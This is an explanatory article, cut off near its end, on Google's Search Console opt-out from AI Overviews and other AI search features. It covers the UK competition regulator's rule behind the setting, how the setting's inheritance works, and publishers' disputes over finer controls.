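# How Google's publisher opt-out from AI Overviews works

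## Why publishers could not leave AI Overviews without losing search visibility

Google's Search generative AI control lets site owners remove their website from the AI-written answers in Google Search while leaving its pages in the ordinary results, the unpaid links outside those answers. The setting is in Search Console, Google's free service for managing a site's presence in Search. Google began testing it with a group of UK site owners on 3 June 2026. On the same day, the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), imposed rules requiring Google to let publishers withhold their content from its generative AI. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* defines a publisher as any party that makes content available on the web, which includes shops and cooking blogs as well as newspapers.

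AI Overviews, the best known of these features, are summaries that Google usually places above the ordinary results. Google shows one only when its systems determine that it would add to those results. AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade site for online marketers. AI Mode is a conversational version of Search that answers in generated text with links. Discover, a personalised feed of articles that people see mainly on their phones, also carries AI Overviews. By June 2026, AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

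Before June 2026, a site owner could not leave AI Overviews without also giving up something in ordinary search, because of how Google collects and uses web pages.

### How a page reaches an AI answer

Google divides Search into crawling, indexing and serving results. There is no central register of web pages, so Google keeps looking for new ones by following links from pages it already knows and reading sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners submit. A program called Googlebot then fetches the pages. An algorithm determines which sites it visits, how often, and how many pages it fetches from each. During the crawl, Google also runs each page's JavaScript in a recent version of Chrome, because many sites use JavaScript to load their text. A site owner can block Googlebot with robots.txt, a text file that states which crawlers may fetch which parts of a site.

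In the next step, indexing, Google analyses the text, images and videos on the page, groups it with any near-duplicates elsewhere on the web, and picks the most representative page of the group as the one it may show. It can then store this information in the index, a database that spans thousands of computers, though not every page is included. When somebody types a query, Google searches the index for matching pages and ranks them by hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location, language and device. A typical result has a title, a link and a snippet (a few lines of text that help the reader decide whether to click).

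AI answers draw on the same index. Google's AI features use retrieval-augmented generation, also called grounding, according to its current guide for site owners. The core ranking systems retrieve relevant, up-to-date pages from the index. Google's AI systems then review those pages and write a response with links to pages that support it. The model often also breaks the question into several related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. If someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. The answer can therefore cite pages that the original query alone would not have found.

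To appear as a supporting link in AI Overviews, a page must be indexed by Google and eligible to appear in Search with a snippet. Google's *AI features and your website*, a guide that predates the opt-out, lists no other technical conditions. A site owner who wanted to leave AI Overviews therefore had to make pages fail one of these conditions, and ordinary search depends on both.

### Grounding, training and fine-tuning

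Grounding uses a page as source material for one answer at the time of the query, without changing the model. Training happens beforehand and changes the model by using large quantities of data to adjust its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. Fine-tuning is a later round of training that adapts an existing model to a task such as writing search answers. Google uses the open web for both grounding and training. According to its current guide for site owners, the AI models in Search use publicly accessible pages to "learn patterns" as well as to ground their responses.

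A site can reverse its consent to grounding, because Google can stop retrieving a page once the owner objects, but it cannot easily reverse its consent to training. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the regulator's final decision, records that Google considered it infeasible to remove text that had already shaped the parameters of the models behind its search answers. The CMA accepted this. Under its *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, Google must keep a publisher's content out of future training if the publisher refuses, but need not remove it from models already trained on it.

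When drafting its rule, the CMA first proposed that publishers should control grounding in Search, and both grounding and training in Google's other AI products. Many publishers objected that if a site refused grounding, Google could fine-tune its search models on the site's content instead. Google replied that fine-tuning was unrelated to concerns about lost traffic. It also argued that the same models do other work in Search, including ranking, so excluding a site's content from fine-tuning could make Google worse at judging that site's relevance. The CMA thought Google could mitigate the risk to ranking and that the benefits outweighed it anyway. The final rule therefore treats fine-tuning as a form of training and covers it in Search too.

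The new setting in Search Console covers only grounding and display. Google says on the help page that the setting does not affect AI training, which publishers have to manage with a different control.

### What the older controls cost

According to the CMA's *Consultation* (2026), Google uses a single crawler, Googlebot, to collect pages for ordinary search results, for AI answers in Search, for products such as the Gemini assistant, and for developing the models behind them. A site that blocks Googlebot therefore also cuts itself off from ordinary search. The CMA observed that publishers could have refused particular uses at the point of crawling if Google had run a separate crawler for each purpose. Google defended the arrangement by arguing that AI is integral to how Search works, so the robots.txt rules for Googlebot were the appropriate control.

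Site owners could also act page by page, with instructions in the page's code. The most drastic, noindex, keeps a page out of Google's index, which removes it from ordinary search results as well as AI Overviews. Few publishers could give up that search traffic. The CMA analysed data from a set of news and press publishers and found that Google Search, including Discover, supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other third-party sources combined. One publisher estimated in an internal document that losing all its traffic from unpaid search results would cost it about £5 million a year in advertising and subscriptions.

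A milder instruction, nosnippet, leaves the page in the ordinary results but removes its snippet, the descriptive text shown with the link. Google confirmed to the regulator that it does not use pages with this instruction to create AI Overviews or display them alongside one. Publishers could therefore already leave AI Overviews, but their links then appeared without descriptive text, next to competitors' links that had it.

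How much traffic publishers lose by using nosnippet is uncertain. The CMA relied on research Google published in February 2019, which found that traffic to publishers fell 45% when search results gave less detail. Google released that figure while arguing against parts of the EU's copyright directive, so it had an interest in showing how much publishers gain from snippets. The results tested were only broadly similar to those nosnippet produces, and the research predates AI answers in Search. It is therefore stronger evidence of a large loss than of the exact percentage. The CMA also thought nosnippet was likely to affect a page's ranking, but it published no figure for that effect.

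Site owners could also restrict snippets partially, using max-snippet to cap their length or data-nosnippet to hide chosen passages of a page. Google (2025) told site owners that stricter settings would limit how their content featured in AI answers. But site owners could not apply these settings to AI answers alone, so using them also limited the ordinary snippets under search links. A change takes effect only after Googlebot revisits the page, which can take from several days to several months. Google-Extended, a robots.txt entry that applies to model training and to products outside Search, did not remove a site from AI Overviews.

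In written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Google called its content controls within Search extensive and pointed to those that limit or remove the text of a search result. There were many controls, but they could not separate AI Overviews from ordinary search results, and Google had known this for some time. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* lists choices the company considered when AI Overviews were still a trial called Search Generative Experience. One would have let publishers keep their content from being displayed in the feature while Google continued to train on it. Another would have let them refuse the use of their content for grounding. The June 2026 setting closely resembles a combination of these two options.

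### From market investigation to binding rule

The CMA's power to intervene comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets it designate a firm as having strategic market status. To do so, the CMA must find that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance, in a particular digital activity. The firm's turnover must also exceed £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide. Designation does not imply wrongdoing or automatically limit what the firm may do.

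Designation allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules on how a firm behaves in the designated activity. The CMA's *Introduction to the Consultation* (2026) sets out the limits on this power. A requirement must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and it must belong to one of the types that the Act lists. The CMA must first consult the public and show that the requirement is proportionate, meaning that it is effective, is no more onerous than necessary, and does not create disadvantages out of scale with its aim.

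The CMA began investigating Google's search business in January 2025. It found that Google had held more than 90% of the UK market among traditional search engines for at least 15 years. It considered AI assistants an emerging threat to that position, but too uncertain to change the outcome. The CMA designated Google on 10 October 2025, according to its own notice, though some press reports, including PPC Land's, give 30 September. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode as parts of Search. It does not cover the Gemini assistant, but the later rule on publishers applies to Gemini where Google supplies it with content crawled for Search.

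On 28 January 2026 the CMA opened a consultation on four conduct requirements, one of them about publishers. It set out three concerns:

- **Choice.** Publishers had too little say over how Google used their search content in generative AI. Because they had no realistic option but to let Googlebot in, Google could obtain material for its AI answers on terms that competitors could not match.
- **Transparency.** Publishers could not see how Google used their content or how readers engaged with it. Google did not tell them how often their pages appeared in AI Overviews, and its terms of service ruled out the automated scraping with which they might have counted for themselves.
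- **Attribution.** AI answers did not always credit their sources accurately or prominently enough for readers to check a claim and for publishers to maintain their brands.

The CMA linked concerns about attribution to publishers' lack of choice. A publisher that cannot withdraw its content has little leverage over how Google credits it. One publisher told the regulator that a separate opt-out would push Google to improve attribution, referrals and accuracy, because Google would then have to persuade sites to stay.

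Google responded within the day, announcing in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was "exploring" a way for sites to opt out of AI features specifically. It also warned against controls that would make Search fragmented or confusing for users. Two weeks later Sulina Connal, who leads Google's news and books partnerships in Europe, told a London conference that the new controls would take time. She argued that they were a "huge engineering project" because AI was integral to how search works (Tobitt, 2026, *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*). Google formally replied to the consultation on 25 February. Its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) supported the aims of the Act but called some of the four proposals disproportionate as drafted. By 18 March Google said it was "developing" the opt-out (Google,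 2026).

On 3 June 2026, the CMA issued its final decision on the Publisher Conduct Requirement, the first conduct requirement it had imposed on Google. Google opened its test in Search Console the same day, less than four months after Connal's remark. The engineering difficulty was at least partly real, since this first version did not work page by page, and Google told the regulator that it needed nine months to build controls that did. Google attributed the setting to publisher feedback and its engagement with regulators, while PPC Land credits the CMA's order. The timing supports PPC Land's reading, because Google announced it was exploring such a control on the day the CMA proposed to require one.

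## What the opt-out excludes and what it leaves in place

A site that opts out no longer appears in Google Search's AI Overviews, AI Mode or the generative AI features in Discover. According to *Search generative AI control*, Google's help page for the setting, Google stops linking to the site in these features and stops using its pages as material for AI answers. Google still crawls, indexes and ranks the site for the rest of Search, and it can still train its models on the content.

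### The three covered features

The list of covered features did not change over the summer. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026) listed the three entries in June, and PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* listed the same three in August. The Discover entry is broader than Google's launch announcement suggested. The announcement gave only "AI Overviews in Discover" as an example, while the help page refers to generative AI features in Discover generally.

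When a site is excluded, Google no longer shows links to it in these features, so the site receives no traffic or impressions from them (an impression is one showing of a link to a user). Google also can no longer use content it has crawled from the site for grounding, which means as input to "an AI response or preview".

The opt-out setting stops both linking and grounding, which is the use of a page's text to generate an answer. An AI answer can draw on a page without linking to it, but a publisher cannot keep its links in AI Overviews while withholding its text from the summaries.

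Opting out also leaves the AI Overview on the results page. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes the feature as a core part of Search that users cannot turn off. They can only select a "Web" filter after searching, which shows text links without such features. A newspaper that opts out may therefore find its ordinary link below an AI Overview that Google wrote from competitors' pages.

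The opt-out's effect is less clear when Google places an older feature inside an AI answer. Top Stories, a row of news headlines that long predates AI Overviews, now sometimes appears inside one. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* gives figures from NewzDash, a company that sells news-visibility tracking to publishers. Among results for trending news topics that contained Top Stories, the row appeared inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of US cases and 17.46% of UK cases. When it did, the standalone version was absent. NewzDash did not publish its sample sizes or collection dates, so these percentages are rough.

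John Shehata, who runs NewzDash, thinks a site that opts out will probably lose its place in these embedded rows. News publishers would then lose a placement they never thought of as an AI feature. Google had still not confirmed this by 1 December, according to *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (Wilson-Beales, 2026). The CMA's ban on penalising sites that opt out applies only outside the AI features, so it may not protect a headline that Google has moved inside one.

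### What Google can still do with an excluded site

Googlebot still crawls a site that has opted out, because the setting restricts what Google does with pages after collecting them. Google also keeps the pages in its index and shows them in ordinary results, and it says the setting does not affect their ranking there. The CMA expects these listings to keep their snippets.

Google may also use the site's content "to power Google Search as a whole". Its example is helping its systems understand the language of queries and web pages. By analysing many pages, a search engine can learn that "car won't start" and "flat battery" often refer to the same problem, and so match a query to a page that uses different words. The help page does not list the other uses.

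The CMA's rule does not prevent this kind of use either. It applies to Google's generative AI features and services, and to the models that generate their responses. It does not cover improvements to how ordinary search interprets a query, unless Google makes them by training one of those models on withheld content.

Google says the new setting also does not override a site's choices to take part in commercial services such as Merchant Center and Google Ads. Retailers use Merchant Center to upload product details, including prices and stock levels, for Google to display. An online shop can therefore exclude its website and still list its products through Merchant Center.

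The help page does not specify whether those uploaded product details could still appear in an AI answer. The exclusion from grounding applies to content "crawled from your site", and a product feed is uploaded rather than crawled. The CMA's rule similarly protects only content that Google's search crawlers collect. The Search Console setting may therefore not be enough for a shop that wants its products out of AI answers altogether.

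Model training continues as well, unless the site also uses Google-Extended.

### Why an answer may still resemble an excluded site's reporting

Google warns site owners that content from other sites will remain in its AI features and "may appear similar to yours". News publishers are particularly exposed because other outlets quickly repeat their stories.

Suppose a local newspaper has excluded its website from AI Overviews and then reveals that the council ignored warnings about an unsafe bridge. A national newspaper rewrites the story and credits the local one. A news portal republishes the original article word for word under a syndication deal, which licenses it to carry the local newspaper's work. Somebody then asks Google why the bridge has closed.

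Google cannot use the local newspaper's page to write the AI Overview, but it can use the pages from the national newspaper and the portal. The Overview may therefore contain the local newspaper's findings, and even some of its phrasing, with links to the other two pages. The local newspaper's article can still appear among the ordinary results below.

This happens because the setting applies to a website, not to an article wherever it appears. The local newspaper could ask the portal to opt out too, or make that a condition of the syndication deal, but it has no comparable control over a rival that has rewritten the facts in its own words. Opting out therefore protects breaking news less than material that other sites cannot easily reproduce, such as a magazine's laboratory tests of washing machines.

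The CMA's rule bars Google from getting around a publisher's opt-out by acquiring the withheld content from other sources. For example, the regulator says Google should not knowingly pay a third party to crawl a site that has opted out. The ban probably does not cover the portal's copy, because Google finds it through ordinary crawling, on the site of a publisher that has chosen to stay in.

A model trained on the newspaper's older articles may also produce an answer that resembles them, by repeating facts from them without retrieving any page. The Search Console setting has no effect on this.

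### How the setting compares with other controls

The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a two-page guide for publishers, lists the uses that Google must let them refuse. The Search Console setting covers only grounding inside Search. The CMA expects Google-Extended to cover the rest: training for Search and for other products, and grounding in products such as the Gemini app.

Two older instructions, nosnippet and noindex, also keep pages out of AI answers, but they have the drawbacks for ordinary search described earlier. The table shows what each control does when a site owner uses it alone.

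| Control | Ordinary listing | Ordinary snippet | AI features in Search | Model training | Gemini app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search generative AI control, set to exclude | Stays | Stays | Removed | Continues | No effect |
| Google-Extended | Stays | Stays | Stays | Blocked for future Gemini models, including those behind AI answers in Search | Grounding blocked |
| nosnippet | Stays | Removed | Removed | No stated effect | No stated effect |
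| noindex | Removed | Removed | Removed | No stated effect | No stated effect |

A publisher must therefore use the first two controls together to stay in ordinary search while keeping its content out of Google's AI answers, model training and the Gemini app.

The entries for nosnippet and noindex under training and Gemini are based on Google's guide for site owners, which describes both as ways to limit what Search shows from a page. For training and grounding in some of its other systems, Google refers owners to Google-Extended. Googlebot must fetch a page before it can read either instruction, so neither stops Google from collecting the text.

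These instructions can also fail if a site owner applies them incorrectly. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Troubleshooting On Blocking Content From AI Mode & AI Overviews* (2025) describes advice Google published in June 2025 for owners whose pages still appeared in AI features despite such instructions. The first step was to check that the instruction was correct and visible to Googlebot. The new setting avoids this problem because the owner changes it in Search Console instead of editing the page's code.

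### How new features come under the setting

Google says it expects to update the list of covered features as it develops Search. The help page gives no timetable and does not specify whether Google will add new features to the list at launch or later. If it adds a feature later, sites that have opted out could appear in that feature in the meantime.

In the UK, paragraph 5(a) of the Publisher Conduct Requirement also legally obliges Google to ensure that its controls "evolve in an appropriate way" as its generative AI services and features change. The duty took effect on 3 December 2026. It applies to what Google shows people in the UK, so it does not oblige Google to extend the setting for users elsewhere.

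The CMA's interpretative notes explain more specifically what "appropriate" means. The regulator expects Google to review the controls actively and extend them as it develops and releases new services. The CMA included development because Google may train a model on publishers' content long before the public can use the product.

The CMA also expects Google to define the scope of the controls without reference to particular products. The definition should include any service that meets three conditions:

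- It produces a substantial amount of AI-generated output.
- It grounds that output on publishers' search content, or uses the content in some other way.
- It produces the output in response to users' queries.

Under this approach, Google could not take a feature outside the controls just by renaming it. But the notes are guidance, and Google may take a different approach if it can show the CMA that it still complies with the rule.

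The CMA originally also wanted Google to publish a list of every product within the definition. Google objected that a list would contradict a definition meant to be independent of products. The CMA dropped the idea, mainly to spare Google from updating the list after every minor change. Google must instead describe each control, its purpose, the content it covers and its main exceptions. The *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* also requires Google to explain each control's scope and technical basis to the CMA. The three-item list on the help page is useful to site owners, but the rule does not require Google to maintain it in that form.

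Search agents are an early test of these provisions. Google announced on 19 May 2026 that it would build AI agents into Search. These are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. According to Fortune (2026), the CMA said its requirements would also apply to the changes Google unveiled that month. In its final decision, the regulator committed to monitoring how Google introduced them.

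The help page's list did not mention agents in June or August. An agent that works inside AI Mode would presumably fall under the existing entry for AI Mode, but the list does not clearly cover one that Google offers separately in Search. Whether the CMA's definition covers an agent would depend on what the agent does. One that reads several websites and writes a report for the user appears to meet all three conditions, but one that mainly fills in a booking form might generate too little text to qualify.

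The opt-out more clearly covers other recent additions, because they are part of features it already applies to. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* that since the summer Google has added carousels of timely articles to its AI search features and made the links there more prominent. A site that opts out loses these links too.

### The dispute over separate switches

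A publisher cannot use the setting to leave only AI Mode or only AI Overviews. Several publishers and trade bodies asked the CMA to require a separate switch for each feature, including any that Google adds later.

The Professional Publishers Association (PPA), a UK trade body for magazines and specialist media, and the reviews site Yelp were among those who argued that the features do different jobs and that people use them differently, so a publisher might reasonably accept one and refuse the other.

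Bargaining power was another concern. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, and the PPA warned that Google could use the prominence of AI Overviews to secure content for its other features. A publisher that felt it needed to appear in AI Overviews would have to supply AI Mode too. With separate switches, it could withhold its content from AI Mode and try to negotiate payment for that use. Some respondents also thought finer controls would help create marketplaces where publishers could license content for particular purposes.

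Google replied that Search is one integrated product, that its AI features change constantly, and that AI Overviews and AI Mode are increasingly merging into a single experience. Users can move from one to the other without losing the context of their question. Google made the argument about merging mainly to oppose separate performance data for each feature, but it also applies to separate opt-outs. If a publisher allowed only AI Overviews, Google might cite its article in the first answer and then have to drop it when the same user asked a follow-up question in AI Mode.

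The CMA accepted that separate switches could be effective but declined to require them. It thought they might be more onerous for Google and that too many options could make it harder for publishers to choose well. It had also seen no evidence that publishers needed them to make meaningful choices. It instead required controls for individual directories and pages, which let a publisher withhold part of its site from all of Google's AI search features. Google has until March 2027 to provide the page-level controls.

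Page-level control does not replace control by feature, because a newspaper could use it to withhold its investigations and leave its recipes available, but not to offer the recipes to AI Overviews alone. The CMA's concern about complexity is also questionable, since publishers satisfied with a single switch could ignore the extra ones. The cost to Google is a stronger objection to separate switches, particularly if the two features continue to merge, but the CMA published no estimate of it.

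Publishers have continued to object since the setting became available to all websites at the end of August. Eilidh Wilson, the PPA's head of policy, complained that a site must leave "all these different features, or none of them", as Abu-Fadel reports. David Buttle, who founded SPUR, a publishers' coalition on AI standards, pointed to Discover, where AI summaries can appear prominently. He argued that publishers may hesitate to opt out when one control affects several Google features.

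Google's argument about merging is weakest for Discover. People scroll through Discover without entering a query, so they do not move from one answer to the next as they do between AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google already provides separate Search Console reports for AI features in Search and in Discover. Wilson-Beales compared these reports for a number of sites and found a much wider gap in Discover between how often people saw a site and how often they clicked. The sites were not a representative sample, but a publisher with similar figures might want to opt out of only Discover's AI features, which the setting does not allow.

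Publishers have neither separate controls nor separate data for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google began adding clicks to its Search Console reports on 1 December 2026, but the Search report still combines the two features, as Schwartz (2026) shows in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*. The CMA permits this because it requires Google to separate data on AI features from data on the rest of Search, but not to break it down by feature.

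## How a site signals the opt-out in Search Console

A site owner opts out by choosing an option in Search Console, without editing any pages. The choice applies to a property, which can be a whole domain or only the pages whose URLs start with a given prefix, so owners can keep one section of a site out of AI answers and leave another in. As of early December 2026, they had no equivalent control for single pages.

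### Choosing a setting

The owner first adds the site to Search Console and verifies it by proving to Google that they control it. A domain property such as example.com covers every address on the domain, including subdomains such as blog.example.com. To verify one, the owner adds a code from Google to the domain's DNS records, the public entries that direct browsers and email to the right servers. A URL-prefix property covers only addresses that begin with a given prefix, such as https://example.com/recipes/. Google accepts simpler proof for these, such as a small file that the owner uploads to the site.

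The owner then selects the property, opens Settings and chooses "Search generative AI". Google offers three options:

- Include allows Google to link to the property's pages in its AI features and to use their content for grounding.
- Exclude stops both.
- Inherit makes the property follow the setting of its parent, a larger property that contains it.

A property without a parent defaults to "include", and one with a parent defaults to "inherit". Since the parent usually defaults to "include" too, a site stays in the AI features until one of its owners changes a setting.

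In response to the CMA's consultation, DMG Media, the Music Publishers Association and the campaign group Movement for an Open Web argued that Google should get publishers' explicit consent before using their content in generative AI. PPC Land objects to the current default on practical grounds, because site owners have to discover the setting, understand its limits and act, and small sites with nobody to follow Google's announcements are the least likely to manage this. The CMA kept the opt-out model, explaining that it was acting on Google's power in search and that the government was dealing with copyright separately.

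The BBC, Guardian Media Group and others had also asked that Google tell publishers about the controls proactively. In its interpretative notes, the CMA expects Google to publicise information about the controls and to direct publishers to that information when they ask. Google does not have to contact each site, but it must report to the CMA on any steps it has taken to inform publishers.

According to PPC Land, Google presents "include" on the settings screen as the way to maximise a site's visibility and warns that "exclude" will end traffic from AI features. The CMA allows this because Google may promote the benefits of its AI features to publishers, and negotiate with them over how they use the controls, without breaching the ban on penalising sites that opt out.

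### When a change takes effect

Google began testing the opt-out setting on 3 June 2026 but only started honouring site owners' choices on 17 June, according to Search Engine Journal. It extended the setting to all websites worldwide on 31 August, according to *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026).

How long a change takes is less clear because Google gives two figures. It says it generally needs "a few days" to exclude a site after the owner changes the setting. It also says it will exclude the site within one to two days "after the control goes live", but does not explain when that is. Search Engine Journal adds the two periods together, while PPC Land treats one to two days as the whole wait. Under either reading, some content can take longer because Google's systems hold temporary copies and the change has to spread between them. A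 site may therefore still appear in an AI Overview after three days even if the setting is working.

Even a week would be faster than nosnippet, which can take months. The delay matters mainly when a site changes the setting, because the setting applies to the whole property. A newspaper that has already opted out does not have to repeat the choice for each new article.

### How properties inherit a setting

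A property that inherits its setting takes it from the closest parent whose owner chose one manually. If no parent has a manual setting, the property follows the top-level domain property, such as example.com. An owner can override the inherited setting at any time by opening the inheriting property and choosing include or exclude. That choice also applies to everything beneath it, unless the owner of a smaller property has chosen differently.

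A domain property is the parent of everything on its domain, while a URL-prefix property is the parent only of addresses that begin with exactly the same characters, including the "http" or "https" and any "www". Many properties are both parents and children. For example, https://example.com/business/ is a child of example.com and the parent of https://example.com/business/cats/.

Suppose a food magazine sets the domain property example.com to exclude because it wants to protect its restaurant reviews. It then sets https://example.com/recipes/ to include, since its recipes bring in readers through AI Mode. Every other property is still at its default. The rule produces these results:

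| Property | Takes its setting from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| https://example.com/reviews/ | example.com | Excluded |
| https://example.com/recipes/cakes/ | https://example.com/recipes/ | Included |
| https://www.example.com/recipes/ | example.com | Excluded |
| http://example.com/recipes/ | example.com | Excluded |
| blog.example.com | example.com | Excluded |
| example.co.uk | Its own default | Included |

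The cakes section has two parents and follows the closer one. The "www" and "http" versions of the recipes section are not children of the property that the magazine set to include, because their addresses begin differently. Their only parent with a manual setting is the domain. The British site at example.co.uk is a separate domain, so the magazine has to opt it out separately.

The "www" row shows how easy it is to enter the wrong prefix. Most sites redirect visitors to one version of each address. If the magazine's pages are at www.example.com but its include setting omits the "www", the setting doesn't cover those pages, and the recipes disappear from AI answers along with the reviews. The safest course is to copy the prefix from the browser's address bar after the page has loaded.

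Choosing include manually also differs from inheriting it, though the two have the same effect at first. Suppose the magazine's video team chose include for https://example.com/video/ in September, when the whole domain was still included. In November, the company sets example.com to exclude. The videos stay in AI answers because a manual choice overrides the parent. If the team had left its property at inherit, Google would have excluded the videos too. Likewise, a section that someone excluded manually stays excluded when the company opts back in, unless someone changes that section's setting.

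This can cause trouble on large sites where different teams or outside companies own different properties. As Schwartz (2026) notes in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice*, Google added a line to its help page in early October about properties that override their parent. Owners of the top-level domain property see a notification when this happens. The notification appears on the setting's page, so an owner who opts out and never returns to that page could miss it.

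### Whole sites, directories and single pages

The opt-out applies to a Search Console property, which can be a single directory, meaning a section of a site whose addresses share a path. Google gives https://example.com/business/ as an example of a property whose owner can choose a setting, and the choice covers the pages below that address. Search Engine Journal calls the opt-out a property-level control, which is more accurate than PPC Land's description of a domain-level control that removes an entire site and cannot block individual addresses or subdirectories.

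PPC Land's article also contradicts itself, because it explains elsewhere how a smaller property can override its parent. It attributes the supposed limit to the CMA's final decision, but the CMA recorded only that Google needed longer to build controls for single pages. Early reporting may have contributed to the confusion. Search Engine Roundtable believes Google published its detailed help page some time after announcing the setting, so the first articles contained little about inheritance.

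Under paragraph 4 of the CMA's notice, publishers must be able to withhold content from grounding in Search "effectively and efficiently" at both directory and page level. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* explains that a directory-level control blocks every address in a section at once, while a page-level control blocks addresses individually. The directory-level duty took effect on 3 December 2026, and the page-level duty follows in March 2027. URL-prefix properties appear to meet the directory-level duty, whereas a setting that worked only on whole domains would already put Google in breach. The CMA could still find that registering a property for each section is too cumbersome to be efficient.

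How useful this is depends on how the site organises its addresses. A newspaper that keeps its investigations under /investigations/ can exclude them with one property, but one that files everything by date, with an investigation and a crossword both under /2026/12/05/, cannot separate them this way. It could move its articles to new addresses, but it would have to redirect every old link, and on a site with decades of archives that is a large project.

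An owner might try to isolate one article by registering its full address as a URL-prefix property. Google gives no instructions for this, and its help page presents prefixes as a way to manage sections. Even if it worked, a newsroom would have to add a property and change its setting for every article it wanted to withhold. Without this workaround, the owner must still use nosnippet or noindex, which also weaken or remove the article's ordinary search listing.

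### The case for page-level control

The CMA wanted page-level control from the beginning. In its January consultation, it said that if publishers could opt out only in bulk, they might have to withdraw a whole section, or even the whole site, to deal with a factual problem with one page. For instance, if AI Overviews kept garbling the dosage in one of a medical charity's leaflets, a charity with only directory-level control would have to remove all its leaflets from AI answers, including the ones that Google summarises correctly.

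The CMA also expected finer control to make the opt-out usable for more publishers. Many sites could withdraw only some of their content without serious loss. If such a site has to make one choice for all its content, it will probably stay in. A site that can withhold part of its content can put some pressure on Google, giving it more reason to offer publishers something in return for the rest. Respondents including the Financial Times, the News Media Association and the ticket seller Trainline thought page-level control would help publishers negotiate terms for supplying their content.

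The Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, told the CMA that Google could do this with a tag on each page, much like the tags it already supports. According to Google's *Robots Refresher* (2025), the web standards community devised robots meta tags, the family that includes noindex and nosnippet, in 1996. The X-Robots-Tag came later. A server sends it alongside a page instead of inside it, so it also works for files such as PDFs.

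A new tag for AI features would solve the problem of the newspaper that files everything by date. Its publishing software could automatically add the tag to every investigation, whatever the URL, and leave it off the crossword, so the newspaper would not need to register any extra properties. A new article would carry the tag from Googlebot's first visit, but the drawback is that a change to an old article would not take effect until Googlebot came back.

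### Google's objections and the CMA's answer

The CMA records that Google opposed page-level control in its response to the consultation. Google argued, among other things, that it had every incentive to fix systematic errors in AI answers, because publishers would already be able to leave the AI features if it kept getting their content wrong. It said removing individual pages would not guarantee that it fixed the cause of an error. It added that it already learned about errors from the large numbers of users who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on AI Overviews.

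This is a fair point about systematic errors, but it does not help the charity with the leaflet. The charity wants to stop one wrong answer about its own work, whether or not Google eventually corrects the underlying fault. A publisher's threat to leave is also weaker if leaving means giving up all its links in a section.

Google also argued that page-level controls would require it to re-crawl content constantly, which would burden both Google and publishers, whose servers have to answer each request. It repeated its earlier warning about a fragmented and confusing experience for Search users.

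The CMA replied that it had seen no evidence that page-level control would need more crawling, and that Google already offered similar precision elsewhere. Tags like noindex already work page by page, and Googlebot reads them on its normal visits. The crawling objection is stronger if publishers also want changes to take effect quickly, as some requested, because Googlebot would have to revisit old pages sooner than usual to notice new tags. Google could avoid this by letting owners submit a list of addresses in Search Console, which requires no crawling.

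The CMA did not respond directly to the warning about confused users when it explained why it kept page-level control. With page-level control, an AI answer might well cite a newspaper on one question and leave it out on the next, but directory-level control already causes this. People searching also rarely know which pages Google considered for an answer.

Google later confirmed that it could provide page-level controls within the nine months it had asked for. It continued to resist publishers' requests for controls that could be automated, worked with other companies' systems or took effect quickly, calling such requirements disproportionate. It also worried that it would build one system and the industry would settle on another, which it thought would harm both publishers and itself.

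In the CMA's January draft, directory- and page-level control appeared only in the interpretative notes, which are guidance. The CMA moved both into the final, binding rule. It also added the words "effectively and efficiently", because a control that was difficult to use would not bring the benefits publishers hoped for. But it did not require automation, interoperability or speed, or tell Google to adopt a tag. Google may choose the design, and the CMA suggested that Google could offer several controls side by side, as it does for removing pages from its index.

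That choice will determine how useful page-level control is. A large newsroom would get little from a Search Console form that accepts one address at a time, but a small site with a single troublesome page might prefer it to editing code. The CMA plans to discuss the design with Google before the deadline, and Google must explain in its compliance reports how it has made the controls effective and efficient at both levels.

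If the industry adopts a different standard, the CMA will consider whether the requirement in paragraph 4 is still appropriate, taking into account what the standard covers and how much work Google would have to do to comply with both. Google must also report any contribution it makes to developing such standards.

### No page-level signal by early December 2026

Google's recent updates for site owners contain no sign of a page-level AI control. In October it revised its guide to controlling what a site shares with Search. *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc* (Schwartz, 2026) lists the additions: the robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, the X-Robots-Tag and the Search generative AI control. The first three work on pages or parts of pages, but Google described all of them as existing options. They also limit what Google shows in ordinary results, so none of them is the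 separate AI signal publishers asked for.

Google changed its documentation again at the start of December, moving the material from its older guide to AI features into its guide on optimising sites for AI search and removing the older guide. The merged guide has a new section on controlling how content appears in AI search. *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the changes and mentions no new tag or page-level setting. Google still had about three months before its deadline, so this does not suggest that it was running late. But publishers could not yet prepare their software, because they did not know whether they would need to add tags, submit lists of URLs or do something else.

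### Why the CMA rejected separate crawlers

Many publishers asked the CMA to go further and make Google use separate crawlers for ordinary search and generative AI. A site could then have allowed the search crawler and blocked the AI crawler in robots.txt, without using Search Console. Because robots.txt can list individual addresses as well as directories, publishers could also have controlled the AI crawler's access to specific pages.

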